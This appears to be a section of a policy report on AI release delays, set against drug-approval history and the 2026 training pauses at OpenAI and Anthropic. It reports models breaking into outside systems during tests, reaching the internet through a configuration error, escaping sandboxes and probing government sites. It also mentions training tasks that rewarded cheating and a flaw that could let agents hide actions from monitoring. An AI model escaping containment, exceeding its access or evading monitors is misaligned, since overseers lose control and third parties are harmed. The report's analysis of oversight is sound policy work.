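The drug cases show that caution can lead to deaths, and that these deaths are harder to see than deaths from a bad product. But the estimates can't be applied directly to AI. A patient with an untreatable disease may have nothing to take while the FDA reviews a drug, whereas a customer waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra could keep using GPT-6 Astra and would miss only the improvements in the newer model.

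That difference can still be worth a lot. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Fable 5.2 is 20 per cent cheaper than Fable 5.1 and blocks about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that an eight-week delay would cost heavy users a substantial amount of money. The loss would be far greater if the delayed model could do something valuable for the first time, such as design an important new drug.

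The drug studies are also weak evidence about the harms that worry AI regulators most. A bad drug mainly hurts the people who take it, while a cyberattack carried out with an AI model can hurt people who have never used the model. None of the withdrawn drugs caused anything like a global catastrophe, so the average benefit of faster drug approval doesn't show that faster releases are safe for AI.

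Kelsey's delay worked partly because patients elsewhere were already taking thalidomide, which produced evidence of its harms. AI developers usually release a model in many countries at once, so waiting produces no such evidence unless someone tests the model or uses it in a limited trial. The 1992 law may be a more useful precedent, because it cut waiting times by paying for more reviewers.

### The training pauses of 2026

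OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI stopped again in September. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its update of 1 September, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. An RL environment is a set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

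| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be a Critical cyber risk | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Most of this training; some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
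| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, with internet access blocked |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, and outside cyber tests | "Several weeks" for the RL environments | Most reinforcement learning and the outside tests; some high-risk environments were still on hold |

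None of these pauses stopped all development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and tests in August. The September pause was wider. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes it as covering evaluation and tool use as well as training.

OpenAI's September training pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, so it must have begun on 20 September. It can't have been caused by OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that agents had probed US government sites. News reports could give the wrong impression about this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) placed the decision hours after the disclosure.

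Both companies used the time to fix specific weaknesses. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them get out, move between systems and reach the live internet. Anthropic built a classifier to catch models trying to escape. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it had paused some training to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments.

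Anthropic had also slowed part of its work before the summer's incidents. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was building them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using, including broken tasks and tasks that rewarded cheating. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work around the same time.

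### The releases that followed

The pauses barely show in the release record. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, which is OpenAI's median interval, although the company had delayed it by several weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later, although Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* had suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its own pause.

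Anthropic and Google had released new flagships about a week earlier. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Fable 5.2 matched or beat its recent models on most alignment measures. The fast return to normal therefore does not prove that anyone cut corners, and OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in between.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a fifth of the 131 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A leading developer can evidently pause much of its most important training for a week or two and stay competitive. Nobody has tested whether it could pause for six months or release half as often for a year.

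The pauses were also voluntary, and both companies acted after something had gone wrong. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on. It still paused some training a few months later. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, Condon reports.

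### The competitive cost of waiting

A developer that delays a release when its competitors don't can lose its lead before it launches. Since early 2024, the median leading model has held the top ECI score for about seven weeks. If a developer delays such a model by eight weeks, a better one will typically come out about a week before it does.

This overstates the threat from rivals, because developers often overtake their own models. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the lead passed from one company to another, or one every three to four months. At that rate, an eight-week wait would use up about half of a typical lead over rivals, which is still a large loss. But customers don't all switch whenever the top score changes, and OpenAI has remained a leading developer after losing the lead before.

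A rule that made every developer wait would hurt each company much less than waiting alone. If every developer delayed every model by eight weeks, the order of release would stay the same and new models would still arrive every two months. The public would be using models about one version older, which is a small drawback compared with the benefit of eight more weeks of useful testing.

Open-weight models make long release delays harder. They trail the best closed models by about four months, so an eight-week delay would halve that gap if open-weight developers kept releasing on schedule. After four months, anyone could download a model about as capable as the one still under review. The delay might slow open-weight developers a little, since some train their models on closed models' answers. But a rule that covered only closed models would lose most of its value after a few months.

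### Delaying release is different from delaying development

A developer that delays a release can keep training the model and using it internally. If its research continues at the usual rate, an extra year's delay would put its staff's model 15 ECI points ahead of the public's, almost the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic created a smaller gap in April, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of cybersecurity concerns, Gizmodo reported. Selected partners could use the model, but the public had to wait until June for Fable 5.

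There are good reasons to accept a gap like this. A company can monitor use by its own staff more closely than use by hundreds of millions of customers, and outsiders can't attack a model's safeguards without access to it. Internal use also exposes faults that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its long-running model.

The main objection is that developers have sometimes safeguarded their public models better than their internal ones. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Before the attack, it didn't monitor all the training and internal runs in which models used tools. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the tests finished. Keeping a model inside the company therefore reduces misuse by customers but can leave the danger from the model's own actions in place.

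The gap also gives the developer an advantage that outsiders can't easily see. Its staff can use the stronger model to build the next one, while lawmakers and most researchers judge AI by the models on sale. If recursive self-improvement is under way, delaying only the public release could make the gap grow faster than 15 points a year. A gap of a few weeks seems acceptable if outside evaluators can study the internal model, but a gap of a year would require limits on development too.

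### What a delay has to be used for

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The drug evidence supports her, since approvals rushed through before a deadline turned out badly while some very quick ones turned out well. But a standard needs conditions that a model can fail. In its spring security effort, Anthropic set strict criteria that each reassigned team had to meet before returning to its usual work. A developer could set similar criteria for a model to meet before it goes on sale.

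Developers could use a delay to build new kinds of tests, repair the training that encourages cheating, and watch a small group use the model. Repeating the existing tests for longer would achieve much less. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. It has since added one such new test, a hacking exercise that the model can't complete without going outside its permitted scope.

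Some of this work continues to cost money after the delay ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If a company later turns off such monitoring because of competition, much of what the delay achieved will be lost.

Outsiders also need time to check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported in October that they had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models three weeks before they reported.
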